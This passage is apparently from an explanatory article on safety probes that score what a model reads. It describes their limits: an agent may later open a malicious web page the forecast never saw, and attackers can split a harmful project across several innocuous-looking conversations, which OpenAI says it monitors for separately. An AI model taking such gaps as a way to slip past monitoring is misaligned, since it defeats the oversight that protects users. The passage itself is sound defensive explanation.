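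The prompt may also be only a small part of what the model will read. An agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, might start from a short instruction and then open files, search the web and run programs. A forecast made from the instruction can't reflect a malicious web page the agent hasn't opened yet. The software can run the probe again whenever new material arrives, but each score covers only what the agent has read so far.

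Attackers can also spread a harmful project over several conversations, each of which looks acceptable on its own. OpenAI says it runs separate automated systems to find unsafe patterns across conversations.
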